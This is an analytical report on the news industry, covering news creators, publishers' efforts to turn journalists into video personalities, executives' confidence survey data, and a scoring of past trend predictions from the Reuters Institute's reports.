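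A single creator, HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of French people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro.

### Do creators take readers from publishers?

The researchers who ran the public survey doubt that creators are such a threat. They call creators "complementary voices" for most audiences, because people who get news from creators use more traditional media than the average respondent. This is true in Kenya and Nigeria, where creators are most popular, and almost without exception in Denmark and the Netherlands, where they are least popular.

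That is good evidence that creators rarely replace publishers completely, but much weaker evidence about time and attention, which worried 70% of the executives. People who enjoy news tend to use more of every source, so creators' followers could be heavy newspaper readers and still read less than they used to. If someone who spent an hour a day on news, all of it in a newspaper's app, started giving half that time to a YouTuber, the survey would count them as a weekly user of both, even though the newspaper had lost half an hour a day. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out how common this is.

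Newman has shifted his emphasis since he called AI and creators "twin threats". In June, with the new public data, he said on the Reuters Institute's podcast that most creator content builds on traditional media's work "rather than replacing it".

The 24-country study supports him on this point. The researchers collected around 40,000 names from people's answers about whom they pay attention to on social media. These counts show who is prominent, but not how many people each creator reaches. The study sorts creators who focus on news into four kinds, which compete with publishers in different ways:

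| Kind of creator | Example | Source of material | Competition for publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Tucker Carlson, United States | Mostly news that others have gathered | Strong for political talk shows and opinion pages |
| Investigation | Johnny Harris, United States | Original research | Weak, because few creators do it |
| Explanation | HugoDécrypte, France | Mostly news that others have gathered | Strong for young audiences |
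| Specialism | Fabrizio Romano, football transfers | Often the creator's own contacts | Strong for subscribers and expert journalists |

Respondents named commentators most often. Commentary is cheap to produce, and online hosts don't have to follow the impartiality rules that bind broadcasters in some countries. Most creators avoid investigations because they are slow and earn very little. If newsrooms closed, commentators and explainers would have much less to talk about.

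Specialists fit the "complementary" description least well. Romano regularly breaks transfer news to 25 million followers on X, which hurts football reporters who publish the same story later. A specialist can also work more cheaply than a newspaper and keep the subscription money, which makes leaving attractive to journalists with their own following. The share of executives who worried about losing talent, 39%, may seem low because the problem is concentrated in large countries such as the United States, where creators can find enough paying followers, and many of the 280 executives work in smaller markets.

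### How the two threats differ

AI answers and creators both use newsrooms' reporting, but publishers lose different things to each. When an AI Overview supplies a fact, the publisher loses a visit from someone who may never have noticed which site it came from. The publisher can lose a habitual reader to a creator, because someone who watches the same person explain the news every evening may never become as attached to a newspaper.

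Only 20% of survey respondents trust chatbots' answers about news. The public as a whole also rates creators as less trustworthy and less impartial than traditional outlets, but finds them more entertaining and easier to understand. People who get news from creators rate them above traditional outlets on every quality in the survey, including trust and impartiality. This is partly because people follow creators they already like, but it still means publishers can't count on winning this audience back by being more reliable.

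The damage from AI is also easier to measure than the damage from creators, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed. When a reader gradually switches to YouTube, the publisher's data doesn't clearly show it. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by 13 points since 2021, and executives may blame creators for losses that come from this general decline in interest.

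In some ways the two threats make each other worse. AI tools cut the cost of making videos, so more creators can compete. As publishers lose search visits, they also lose chances to turn strangers into regular readers, while creators compete for the same people. The executives' plans to escape AI also bring them into closer competition with creators. They gave video a net score of +79, partly because they think AI can't easily summarise it, and opinion a score of +55. Creators are strongest in these two areas. Original investigations, at +91, are the safest choice against both AI and creators.

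Yet AI threatens some creators as well. A chatbot can do much of what an explainer does, since both condense other people's reporting, and the chatbot can answer follow-up questions. AI-made videos also compete with creators' videos in the same feeds. The trends report cites a Guardian investigation which found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-made videos. Creators whom people watch for their personality or opinions are better protected, because a summary of Joe Rogan's three-hour conversations would not give his listeners what they came for. Publishers have some of the same protection if their writers are well known, but they have none for wire stories without bylines.

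### Partnership and accuracy

Newman thinks publishers and creators could work together, and half of the executives planned to use creators to help distribute their content. Such partnerships make sense where the creator mainly explains or comments, because the creator gains the support of the newsroom's reporters and lawyers, and the newsroom gains an audience of 25-year-olds it can't reach itself.

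The main difficulty with news creators is their standards. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting business, interviewed creators and found that many did not accept traditional norms of objectivity and impartiality. Mistakes can also spread widely before anyone checks them. In December 2025 Nick Shirley, a right-wing American YouTuber, posted a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. It drew more than 100 million views. Vice President JD Vance promoted it and federal investigations followed, despite what Newman calls limited evidence.

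FT Strategies has proposed Information Credibility Guidelines for creators who care about accuracy but have no editor to check their work. Some press regulators say they would consider creators who agree to follow their codes. Both schemes are voluntary, so they will mostly attract people who are already careful, unless platforms start to favour those who sign up. A bill before Spain's parliament in June 2026 would impose a legal duty by extending the right to have false information corrected so that it also covers influencers with large followings.

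## How newsrooms turn journalists into creators

To compete with creators, 76% of the news executives surveyed for the Reuters Institute's trends report said they would try to get their staff to behave more like creators in 2026. Half planned to partner with creators to distribute content, 31% planned to hire creators, for example to run social media accounts, and 28% wanted to set up creator studios or joint ventures.

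Several projects had found an audience by late 2026, but few publishers have disclosed what they earn from them. The main risk is that a journalist who becomes well known can leave and take much of the audience with them.

*Creators are the new editors*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, lists the habits that journalists are borrowing: speaking directly to the audience, posting often, giving personal context and having a recognisable voice. For example, a court reporter who used to write only a 600-word story after a hearing might now also film herself outside the court explaining the verdict in 90 seconds, then answer viewers' questions that evening. If people like her explanations, some will follow her as well as the newspaper.

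The arrangements differ in who does this work and who benefits from it:

| Approach | Who makes the videos | Whose account | How the money is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training existing staff | Reporters, alongside their other work | Usually the publisher's | Ordinary salaries |
| Hiring creators | Young creators on the payroll | The publisher's | Ordinary salaries |
| Partnering with established creators | The creator, with the publisher's producers and sales staff | Depends on the contract | Negotiated, often as a share of revenue |

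### Training existing staff

Training is the cheapest way to start, because the publisher already employs the reporters. Wired wants to turn its best-known writers into "platform personalities" who appear on TikTok and Instagram and at live events. The New York Times has put its correspondents' faces on its homepage, and in March 2026 it hired an editor to coach reporters in video. The Times produced twice as many reporter-led videos in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Inside the newsroom push to turn print reporters into video talent*. That figure doesn't measure views or subscriptions.

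The Wall Street Journal opened a "Talent Lab" in spring 2026 and has since held group training for nearly 200 journalists. They learn to film vertical video, speak on podcasts and write newsletters, and small groups get individual coaching.

The Economist, which for years avoided bylines, does not formally train its journalists as creators. It works with those who already feel comfortable on camera, and more than 90 have appeared in its short videos in two years. In autumn 2025 it launched Insider, which produces two video shows a week for subscribers only. Reuters Institute's *Five things we learned at Newsrewired 2026 about the future of news* reports that 75% of The Economist's base engage with Insider regularly. Insider runs on The Economist's own platform, so it may help keep subscribers but does little to reach new readers who used to arrive from Google.

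Few newsrooms give their staff this much support. In FT Strategies' *Future Newsroom Study*, most newsrooms were trying to make existing staff more like creators, but 68% of those offered only limited training. So some of the 76% in Newman's survey may plan to do little more than ask reporters to make videos.

### Hiring young creators

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, has built one of the largest creator units. The trends report listed about 60 creators, designers and video editors. By spring 2026 the teams had grown to around 100 people, 25 to 30 of whom produced original content, according to Digiday's *Inside The Daily Mail's creator-led content playbook*. Some had their own followings before they joined. The creators attend the morning editorial meetings and publish on Mail-branded accounts, so the company keeps the accounts if a creator leaves.

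The creators' videos average 250,000 to 300,000 views, only a little more than the Mail's main account (about 250,000) and Mail Sport (about 200,000). The creators also start with a large advantage, since the Mail's main TikTok account has 26.5 million followers, the most of any publisher in Press Gazette's *The news publishers on Tiktok with biggest growth since 2024*.

At 10 to 20 videos a day, the creators would bring in roughly 75 million to 180 million views a month. DMG says its accounts get 6 billion to 7 billion views a month, so the creators would account for about 1% to 3% of the total. The company has attracted sponsors but has not disclosed the revenue. If each of the 100 people cost £50,000 a year, an invented figure, the unit would need £5 million a year to break even.

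CNN Creators started more slowly. CNN International broadcast an introductory version on 23 October 2025 and planned to move the show to a new studio in Doha, Qatar, in early 2026, according to NewscastStudio's *CNN launching ‘Creators’ initiative for digital native storytelling* (2025). The studio did not open until September 2026 (CNN, 2026), and the team was still adding producers in November. The British magazine Prospect found that a CNN Creators video about AI had 17,000 views on YouTube, though the project's videos had drawn more on other platforms. One video is a poor guide to the whole project, and CNN does not seem to have published overall audience figures.

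Mediahuis, a large newspaper publisher in the Netherlands, launched SPIL in June 2025 for people aged 15 to 25. Journalists in their twenties present the news on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, separately from the company's established newspapers. SPIL, now called SPILNEWS, added a series in May 2026 in which five young creators give their opinions on social issues, according to Retriever's *SPILNEWS gives young people a voice with new video series Hotline*. Mediahuis does not seem to have published audience or revenue figures for SPILNEWS.

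SPILNEWS faces strong competition. NOS Stories, the Dutch public broadcaster's youth brand, has 1.3 million TikTok followers, and one young creator, Benderbij, has 600,000. Reuters Institute's *Netherlands* (2026) also reports that SPILNEWS has complained about "shadow-banning", in which TikTok shows an account's videos to fewer people without telling the owner.

### Partnering with established creators

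A publisher can also work with someone who already has an audience. In spring 2025 the Independent, a British news site, made the YouTuber Adam Clery creative director of a new studio and put its name beside his on his football channel. Clery presents the videos, while the Independent helps with production, promotion and advertising sales.

The Independent's football channel gained more than 30,000 subscribers soon after launch and had 148,000 by late August 2025, Brooker (2025) reports in *Independent's video and podcast Studio aims to become biggest revenue driver*. The Media Leader's *Journalism and creator economy ‘converge’ at The Independent* reports that the channel was already profitable, thanks partly to sponsorship from the sports streaming service Dazn. The reported profit is for the channel, not the whole studio, which had 18 staff and also made podcasts. The Independent expects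 the studio eventually to become its biggest source of revenue, but does not seem to have published results for 2026.

The Independent had no fixed revenue share for creators when the studio opened, according to Digiday's *The Independent bets big on individual talent-led verticals*. It decides pay case by case, and its head of content, Al Brown, wants some shows to have "elements of shared ownership". Owning part of a show gives a creator a reason to stay, but it means the publisher gives up some of the profit.

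Vox Media's podcasts are the clearest commercial success. They brought in more than $80 million in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *James Murdoch, intent on ‘thoughtful journalism,’ buys half of Vox Media* (2026). The company provides sales, marketing, distribution and production for nearly 50 shows. Its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, presents the podcasts as part of its response to the loss of search traffic. The podcast network was Vox Media's fastest-growing business, according to a press release about the sale to Murdoch cited in Tobitt's *James Murdoch buys Vox, New York Magazine and podcast network*.

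The hosts take a large part of the $80 million in revenue, though. AdExchanger reports that Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway, who host Pivot, were to receive $20 million under their contract. The trends report describes their deal as a revenue share that also covers related podcasts, and says many such deals heavily favour the talent.

The terms of the deal between a publisher and its hosts determine who bears the risk. Suppose a podcast sells $2 million of advertising a year and costs $400,000 to produce. If the hosts take 60% of revenue, they get $1.2 million and the publisher keeps $400,000 after costs. If sales then halve, the hosts get $600,000 and the publisher breaks even. But if the publisher had guaranteed the hosts $1.2 million, it would lose $600,000.

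Hosts can also leave when their contracts end. Tani (2026), in *Vox Media tried to sell its podcasts, and itself*, found that rival audio companies looked at Vox Media's podcasts but preferred to wait and hire individual hosts. Swisher and Galloway talked to other networks before deciding to stay. James Murdoch evidently thought the network was worth buying anyway, but the price also covered New York magazine, so it doesn't show what the podcasts alone are worth.

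Most publishers can't copy Vox Media because they have no stars of this kind and no national sales team to offer them. Current affairs can also be hard to sell to advertisers, Brown told The Media Leader, so football and podcasts about health may do little to pay for news.

### What it costs a newsroom

Making videos leaves reporters less time for reporting, unless the videos replace articles. If the nearly 200 journalists who attended the Wall Street Journal's training each spent half a day a week on video, the newspaper would lose the equivalent of about 20 full-time reporters. Explaining a finished story on camera takes less time than also editing the video, writing captions and replying to comments. Either way, reporters have less time for the original investigations that the same executives want.

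Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when a reporter's public image has commercial value. At the Daily Mail, Mimi Yates makes daily news videos and reports on subjects such as working people who are homeless. She has also appeared in a TikTok campaign for the clothes retailer Primark that imitated a news report. Viewers might reasonably wonder whether she could later investigate Primark. The Mail launched its social channel about personal finance, This is Money, in partnership with Nationwide, whose savings accounts and mortgages the channel ought to compare with those of other lenders.

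CNN Creators raises a similar question about government influence. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site hostile to the project, quotes a CNN spokesman saying Qatar would pay for "facilities and technical support". CNN calls the show editorially independent. The young presenters in Doha may find some subjects harder to cover than others, though the arrangement doesn't show that Qatar influences the journalism.

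Capital, a Bulgarian business newspaper, is writing rules for journalists who also want to work as individual creators. Its editor-in-chief, Ivaylo Stanchev, says in the trends report that the aim is to prevent conflicts of interest and damage to the newspaper's reputation. Useful rules would have to settle whether a reporter may accept sponsors and who checks posts before publication. They would also have to settle who keeps an account when its presenter leaves, which is much easier to agree on before the account has many followers.

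Creators often attract people with their opinions, which is a problem for newsrooms that want to appear impartial. A political reporter who jokes about a minister on a personal account may make the newspaper look biased, even if every article is fair. Dave Jorgenson, who made comic news videos for the Washington Post, avoids some of this by making himself the butt of the joke. In CJR's *Defusing Misinformation Through Humor* (2026), he said that his videos are also fact-checked and that he corrects mistakes. Reporters can therefore have a recognisable style without taking sides, though not all of them can do it with humour.

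A reporter who appears on TikTok every day is also easier to recognise on the street. In the Netherlands, where SPILNEWS builds its videos around young journalists, reports of intimidation, threats and violence against journalists have risen for three years in a row. Those figures cover all journalists, so they do not show that video caused the rise. Publishers that ask staff to become more visible still have good reason to plan for abuse in advance, for example by having someone other than the reporter moderate the comments.

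Success on camera also complicates pay. Newspapers often give good reporters a raise by making them managers. Jorgenson says the Post tended to do this, but he wanted to earn more and keep making videos. If a publisher instead gives its stars a share of revenue, reporters whose work nobody can sponsor, such as those who cover the courts, may feel less valued.

### Dave Jorgenson and the Washington Post

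Jorgenson's departure is the example that worried publishers cite most readily. He launched the Post's TikTok account in 2019 and became its public face. In February 2025 he started a weekly series called Local News International, which the Post produced but he published on his own channel. Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post’s TikTok guy will publish a Post-produced news series* (2025) noted that most publishers refuse such arrangements because they fear the journalist will leave and take the audience. Five months later, he left and named his new company Local News International (LNI).

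The Post's "Universe" channel on YouTube, which had carried his videos, had 54 million views in April 2025, its peak, and 8.2 million in September, a fall of 85%. Brooker (2026), in *How Dave Jorgenson took the Washington Post video audience with him*, also compares the channels in January 2026:

| Channel | Videos | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| LNI on YouTube | 14 | 22.4 million |
| Washington Post on YouTube | 139 | 20.7 million |
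| Washington Post Universe on YouTube | 9 | 3.2 million |
| LNI on TikTok | 13 | 2.2 million |
| Washington Post Universe on TikTok | 8 | 1.9 million |

LNI had more YouTube views than the Post's main channel, with a tenth as many videos. By August 2026 it was profitable and had more than 425,000 YouTube subscribers, up from 258,000 in February. Part of its income comes from advising other newsrooms on video, and it also has a grant.

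The case shows that a presenter can rebuild a large audience within months and that a publisher's channel can shrink quickly without him. Jorgenson's departure may not explain the whole fall, because April was the channel's best month and some decline was likely anyway. His two bosses in the video department, Micah Gelman and Lauren Saks, left with him and co-founded LNI. The head of WP Ventures, a new part of the newsroom that made stories for social media, left at about the same time, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post’s ‘TikTok Guy’ and Head of WP Ventures Both Exit Paper*. The Post therefore lost Jorgenson and much of the team that made and managed its videos.

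Not everyone moved with him. LNI and Universe together had 25.6 million YouTube views in January, less than half of Universe's peak. On TikTok, Universe still averaged 242,000 views per video, more than LNI's 169,000. The Post seems to have benefited from owning that account.

View counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Someone who enjoyed a sketch on YouTube may never have considered paying for the newspaper, and none of these figures show how many subscribers the Post lost. Jorgenson is an unusually successful example, and reporters are more likely to profile presenters who prosper after leaving than those who attract few viewers.

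Jorgenson says he left partly because the Post did not give video enough support. He has an interest in saying so, but the Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, also admitted in a memo to staff that video had not kept up with changes in how people get news. If Jorgenson is right, the Post erred by giving him too little reason to stay, rather than by making him famous. A part-ownership deal like those the Independent is considering might have helped keep him.

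### Does a visible reporter build trust?

Supporters of these projects argue that the risk is worth taking because people trust a person they know more than an institution. Taneth Evans, head of digital at the Wall Street Journal, told Digiday that "our journalists are our biggest differentiator" now that many people see news as a commodity. Newman argues that platforms keep much of the money from large audiences, so publishers need closer relationships with readers who might subscribe.

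The best evidence for the trust argument is indirect and comes from creators' own audiences, who trust creators more than they trust traditional media. On the Reuters Institute's podcast, Newman suggests this is because creators seem personally accountable and independent. A staff reporter can be just as accountable by answering questions and correcting mistakes under her own name. But she isn't independent of a news organisation while she works for one, so the finding may only partly apply to her.

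The Economist says that audio and video have improved audience retention, but it has not said by how much. Subscribers who watch its Insider videos are probably those who already liked The Economist most, so they might have stayed anyway. A publisher could test the effect of its reporters' videos by promoting them to a random half of new subscribers and comparing how many in each half cancel within a year.

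## Why leaders trust their own company more than journalism

In the survey for the Reuters Institute's trends report, 53% of news executives were confident about their own company's prospects in the year ahead, but only 38% were confident about the prospects for journalism. Both figures have fallen by 22 percentage points since 2022, so the gap is still 15 points.

The gap could come from wishful thinking, or the executives could work at healthy companies and be right about both their own company and journalism. Their confidence is also compatible with the search forecast, because the confidence questions cover one year and the search question covers three.

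### More doubt, but not much pessimism

*Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2022* (Newman, 2022) found that 60% of executives were confident about journalism, 30% were neutral and 10% were not confident. In the 2026 edition, 38% were confident, 44% were neutral and 18% were not confident. The confident share fell by 22 points, while the neutral share rose by 14 and the not confident share by eight.

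Some coverage makes this sound worse than it is. Executives who are confident about journalism outnumber those who are not by two to one, but the Irish Times' *Media’s to-do list for 2026 looks more daunting than ever* (2026) describes media executives as "generally pessimistic", and The Wire also writes of "pessimism". MediaPost's *The Plight Of Publishers* gives the 60% figure as the result for 2025 instead of 2022, which makes a four-year decline look as if it happened in one year. The 2025 figure was actually 41%. A drop of three points is about eight people in a sample of 280, so a slightly different group of respondents could account for it.

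A "neutral" answer isn't optimistic, though, and the more recent changes look worse than the earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of executives answering "confident" fell 13 points, while "neutral" rose 11. Between 2024 and 2026, "confident" fell another nine points and "not confident" rose six. "Pessimistic" is still a poor description of the executives as a group, but it fits the last two years better than the two before.

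### The record since 2020

Each edition's survey took place at the end of the previous year. A dash means that the edition's main findings give no figure.

| Edition | Confident about journalism | Neutral | Not confident | Confident about own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46% | – | – | 73% |
| 2021 | 53% | – | – | 73% |
| 2022 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 44% |
| 2024 | 47% | 41% | 12% | – |
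| 2025 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 56% |
| 2026 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 53% |

The gap is older than AI search. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2020* (2020) already described "a confidence gap in the industry" of 27 points, much wider than the gap now.

Confidence in journalism rose during the pandemic, while respondents' confidence in their own companies stayed at 73%. Newman explained that record audiences had shown how much the public valued reliable information (Tobitt, 2021, *Media trends survey*). On the Reuters Institute's podcast that winter, he said he had expected "a huge amount of gloom and doom".

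Executives' confidence in their own companies then fell by 31 points in one year. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2023* (2023) attributes the fall to rising costs, weaker advertising and slowing subscriptions after Russia invaded Ukraine. The price of paper had doubled for some publishers. By 2025 more than half of the executives were confident about their companies again, but confidence in journalism was still falling.

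*News media trends for 2024* (Maher and Ponsford, 2024) reported that less than half of news leaders were confident about their company's prospects "for the second year running", but this combines two measures. The 44% for 2023 measured leaders' confidence in their own companies, while the 47% for 2024 measured their confidence in journalism.

Comparisons between years are rough. The 2020 survey covered 32 countries and the latest one 51. Newman also changed the question from "your company's prospects" in 2022 to "your company's business prospects" by 2025, which puts more emphasis on money.

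### The reasons executives gave

Newman identified three main reasons for low confidence in journalism from comments that executives wrote for the 2026 edition. He doesn't say how many executives gave each reason, so readers can't rank them by frequency.

One reason leaders trust their own company more than journalism is uncertainty about AI, and fear that news will become even harder to find through search engines and social media. Another is that traditional media are losing touch with younger people and those who have little interest in news. Executives worry that these groups will rely more on social media, including creators, and come across more unreliable information.

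The third reason is political. Many respondents worry about politicians who ignore journalists, denigrate them or threaten them with legal action. The Reuters Institute cites a White House web page with an "Offender Hall of Shame", which accuses news organisations such as CBS News and the Washington Post of distorting their coverage. In Britain, a row with Donald Trump over the editing of a speech led the BBC's director general to resign and Trump to claim $10 billion in damages.

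Executives also mentioned falling traffic and the loss of funding from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which used to support independent media in many countries. Newman also cites low public trust and the declining influence of established news organisations, according to Oxford's summary of the trends report.

AI search can't explain the whole decline since 2022. Confidence in journalism had already dropped from 60% to 47% by the 2024 edition, several months before Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2024* (2024) lists rising costs, falling advertising revenue, slower subscription growth and harassment of journalists among the executives' concerns. Some were already nervous about generative AI, but they had not yet seen its effect on their search traffic.

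Political attacks are an even older complaint that also appears in the 2020 and 2022 editions, though they may have become more serious since then. They also help explain why an executive could worry about journalism but not much about their own company. The end of American aid can close a news site in a poor country without affecting a Norwegian newspaper's finances. Most of the respondents work in Europe or the United States, and some may have been thinking about journalists elsewhere.

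### Are the executives' companies really in better shape?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the companies in Newman's invited sample are doing better than most. In the 2022 edition, he warned that many publishers outside the survey still depended on print and other declining sources of income. *Journalism and Technology Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) notes that many of the 56% who were confident about their business worked for richer subscription publishers in Northern Europe or the United States.

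Such a sample can produce a gap between leaders' confidence in their own company and in journalism, even if everyone in it judges perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 publishers. Thirty have loyal subscribers, and all of them will have a good year. The other 70 depend on advertising, and only 14 of them will have a good year. A researcher surveys 20 publishers from each group. All 20 subscription publishers and four of the others, 60% of the sample, say they are confident about their own business, and they are all correct. All 40 could also correctly say that most of the country's publishers face a bad year, since only 44 of the 100 will have a good one.

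The 2020 edition supports the idea that executives' confidence reflects their organisation's circumstances. Only 46% of respondents from public service broadcasters were confident about their own organisation, compared with 73% of the whole sample. Several of these broadcasters faced budget cuts, and many were losing television viewers to services such as Netflix. If executives automatically praised their own employer, the broadcasters' staff should have done so too. The sharp fall in confidence in 2023 also suggests that executives respond to bad financial news.

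Even at 46%, the broadcasters might have been too optimistic. The institute didn't publish the broadcasters' answers about journalism, so readers can't tell whether the gap was smaller among them.

### A firm's finances and a profession's prospects

The two questions also concern different things, since a company can do well while journalism does badly, or the reverse. For example, a newspaper can make a profit in a year when governments jail reporters.

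The same event can make executives more confident about their own company and less confident about journalism. At the end of 2024, many publishers expected Trump's second term to bring them more readers, and some hoped for more subscribers. The executives also feared political attacks on the press. An editor who expected both would have been right to feel confident about the company but not about journalism. AI could have a similar effect. Some executives in the 2026 survey think that a flood of unreliable AI-generated content will make trusted publishers more valuable, even as it makes the public worse informed.

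Survey answers since 2020 fit this explanation well. Leaders' confidence in their own company fell most when costs rose, and their confidence in journalism rose when the public turned to the news during the pandemic. If both questions measured only a general mood, the answers should have moved together more closely.

### What executives can't see, and what they may overrate

An executive knows about their own company's new app, its planned redundancies and the advertiser who has just renewed a contract. Rival companies have plans too, but outsiders mostly hear about their job cuts. This difference in information alone could make the rest of the industry look worse than it is.

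Executives answer "neutral" more often about journalism than about their own business, as they would if they were less sure about companies they can't see into. In both the 2022 and 2025 editions, which give the full answers to both questions, "confident" is 15 points less common for journalism, "neutral" is ten points more common and "not confident" is five points more common. The same pattern could also appear if executives overrated their own companies.

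People often rate their own case above the average, and the 2022 edition contains a possible example. In that survey, 65% of executives rated their own organisation's coverage of climate change as good, while only 34% said the same of coverage in general. That gap is twice as large as the one for business prospects, and it can't come from asking about two different things, because both questions were about the quality of coverage. But the leading newsrooms in the sample may cover the climate better than most, since they can afford specialist reporters. Showing that the executives overrated their own coverage would require an independent assessment.

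### Finance chiefs show a similar gap

Executives in other industries also tend to be more hopeful about their own company than about the world around it. In a quarterly survey, American finance chiefs rate their optimism from 0 to 100. For the third quarter of 2026, the Richmond Fed (2026), a regional bank in the US central banking system, reports an average of 69.7 for the respondent's own company and 60.3 for the US economy. The gap was about ten points in the previous quarter too. These are average scores, not percentages of people, so they don't show that the gap is 50% larger among news executives.

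A survey by two accounting bodies, AICPA and CIMA, is easier to compare with Newman's because it reports the share of people who are optimistic. It was also conducted in November 2025, the month his survey opened. FM magazine's *US finance leaders feel better about their companies, worse about economy* reports that 41% of 241 finance leaders and chief executives were optimistic about their own company and 28% about the American economy. The 13-point gap is close to the 15-point gap among news executives.

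One quarter earlier, however, the figures were 37% and 34%. A fixed habit of favouring one's own company is unlikely to explain why the gap grew from three points to 13 in a single quarter. Something else must have changed, either in the economy or in who answered.

The gap also shrinks when finance chiefs give numbers instead of describing their mood. In the Richmond Fed's figures, they expect their own revenue to rise by an average of 7.7% in 2026 and their own prices by 5.3%. After allowing for the price rises, their sales would grow by:

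1.077 / 1.053 − 1 ≈ 2.3%

They expect the economy to grow by 1.9% over the next four quarters, only slightly less. Their median forecast for growth in their own sales in 2026 is about 1%, lower than the median of 2.0% for the economy. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and large companies count for more in these figures than in the optimism scores. Still, it suggests that people who give their own company a higher score don't always expect it to beat everyone else.

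### What would settle the question

The published data show that leaders' confidence in their company is tied to its finances and that the two questions measure partly different things. The data can't show how much of the 15-point gap comes from strong companies in the sample, from leaders knowing more about their own plans, or from leaders flattering themselves.

The published figures don't show how many executives are confident about their own company but not about journalism. At least 15% of the sample, or about 42 people, must have been. The other 85% could all have been confident about both or about neither. But the number with split views could also be much higher, if many of those who were confident about journalism were worried about their own company. Newman could settle this by publishing how many people gave each combination of answers, preferably with separate figures for subscription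 publishers, advertising-funded sites and public broadcasters.

A future survey could also ask executives for two forecasts of search traffic, one for their own company and one for the average publisher. If they expected their own companies to lose 43% but the average publisher to lose 60%, they might be overconfident or they might run stronger companies. Researchers could tell which by checking the companies' actual search traffic three years later.

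## How well the annual predictions have held up

Of 14 testable predictions from four earlier editions of the trends report, five came true, three were partly right and six were wrong. In recent editions Newman has usually been right about the direction of change but less reliable about its timing. He gives so few numbers that his record is very little help in judging whether to trust a figure such as 43%.

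### Almost 20 years of predictions

Newman wrote these reports for about a decade before the Reuters Institute began publishing them in 2016. Newman (2015) numbered many of his forecasts in *Journalism Media and Technology Predictions 2015*, with ten for mobile phones, ten for journalism and six for that year's "digital election" in Britain. Newman (2016) drew on a survey of about 130 digital leaders for *Journalism, Media and Technology Predictions 2016*, fewer than half as many as for the 2026 report.

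The Reuters Institute says the 2026 edition is the tenth it has published, but it may be the eleventh. Newman described the 2016 edition as the institute's first, and Oxford's archive record for *Journalism, media and technology predictions 2016* also names the institute as publisher. One edition a year from 2016 to 2026 makes 11. A full record of the predictions would therefore start with the 2016 edition.

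### Expectations, plans and predictions

Each edition mixes what executives expect, what they plan to do and what Newman himself thinks will happen. These need different tests.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of executives expected their income from subscriptions and other paid content to grow. A year later, the Reuters Institute reported that most publishers with a paid model had slightly more subscribers or about the same number. This roughly matches what the executives expected, though the later report measured subscribers rather than income and the two surveys had different respondents.

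Some expectations are hopes that can last for years without anyone testing them. In the 2017 edition, 70% of executives thought that worries about fake news on social networks would strengthen their position, which the Online Journalism Blog called the funniest part of the report. In the 2026 edition, 52% thought that AI-made content and misinformation could strengthen news organisations, and Newman warned that some of this might be wishful thinking.

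Publishers' plans can only be tested against what they go on to do. At the end of 2024, executives planned to put much more effort into Bluesky, a social network similar to X, giving it a net score of +38. A year later its score was −11. The reversal shows how quickly a plan can go out of date, but not that publishers failed to carry it out, since they may well have increased their effort in 2025 and then been disappointed. Their plans for X have been steadier, with negative scores in each of the last four editions.

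Newman's own predictions mostly appear under headings such as "What might happen this year". These are the easiest to score, provided he makes clear what would count as being right.

### The 74% who worried about search

The executives' best-known warning is about search. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025), 74% said they were worried about losing search referrals that year. Chartbeat's data from almost 2,000 news sites showed no overall decline at the time, but Google Search traffic fell by a third over the following year.

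The executives deserve some credit for worrying about search traffic before the loss appeared in the overall figures. They had been slower with social media traffic, which 63% were worried about losing in the 2024 edition, after Facebook referrals had already fallen 48% in 2023.

A worry that comes true is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than an accurate number. Suppose at the end of 2024 one executive forecast a 10% fall in search traffic, another forecast 30%, and a third said only that she was worried. Traffic then fell by 33%. The forecasts were wrong by 23 and three percentage points, so the second was clearly better. The worried executive could also say she had been right, but she could have said the same after a 5% fall. If traffic had risen, nobody could have called her wrong, because it is reasonable to worry about things that don't happen.

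Executives also worry about many things at once. In the 2023 survey, 72% were worried about people avoiding the news, and 54% feared that new laws on harmful content would make it harder to publish stories that governments dislike. Some worries on a long list are bound to come true, so singling out the one about search afterwards makes the executives look more far-sighted than they would if judged on the whole list.

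Newman's own warning came a year earlier, in January 2024, four months before AI Overviews became standard in the United States. He wrote that AI in search was likely to reduce the flow of readers to news sites "over time". He was right about the direction, but he gave no deadline, so the prediction could not have been proved wrong.

### Rules for scoring

A prediction counts here only if it names an event or a quantity and a date. If Newman gives no date, the deadline is the end of the year in the edition's title. The possible results are:

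- **Hit:** the event happened by the deadline.
- **Partly right:** only part of it happened by then.
- **Miss:** it did not happen by then, even if it happened later.
- **Too vague to judge:** two fair-minded people could disagree about whether it happened.

This sample follows a fixed rule because a sample of well-remembered predictions would probably contain too many successes. It includes every possible takeover on Newman's list in the 2016 edition that names the company for sale. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions each contribute their first three predictions about a checkable action by a large technology company or a government.

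The institute does not seem to have published a full assessment of its predictions. Newman used to review them more openly. The 2016 edition has a page on the previous year's predictions. In it, he admits that his forecast of 20 million Apple Watch sales in the first year "looks like an over-estimate" and that social media had mattered less in the British election than he had expected. He also wrote that he could be "held accountable at the same time next year". The last four editions mention earlier predictions only in passing, and mostly the successful ones.

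### The results for four earlier editions

| Edition | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | BT or a foreign company buys the broadcaster ITV | ITV remained independent | Miss |
| 2016 | Apple buys Box or Dropbox | Apple bought neither | Miss |
| 2016 | Twitter buys Nuzzel, a news app | Twitter acquired it in 2021 | Miss |
| 2016 | A rival platform buys Twitter | Twitter had no new owner until Elon Musk in 2022 | Miss |
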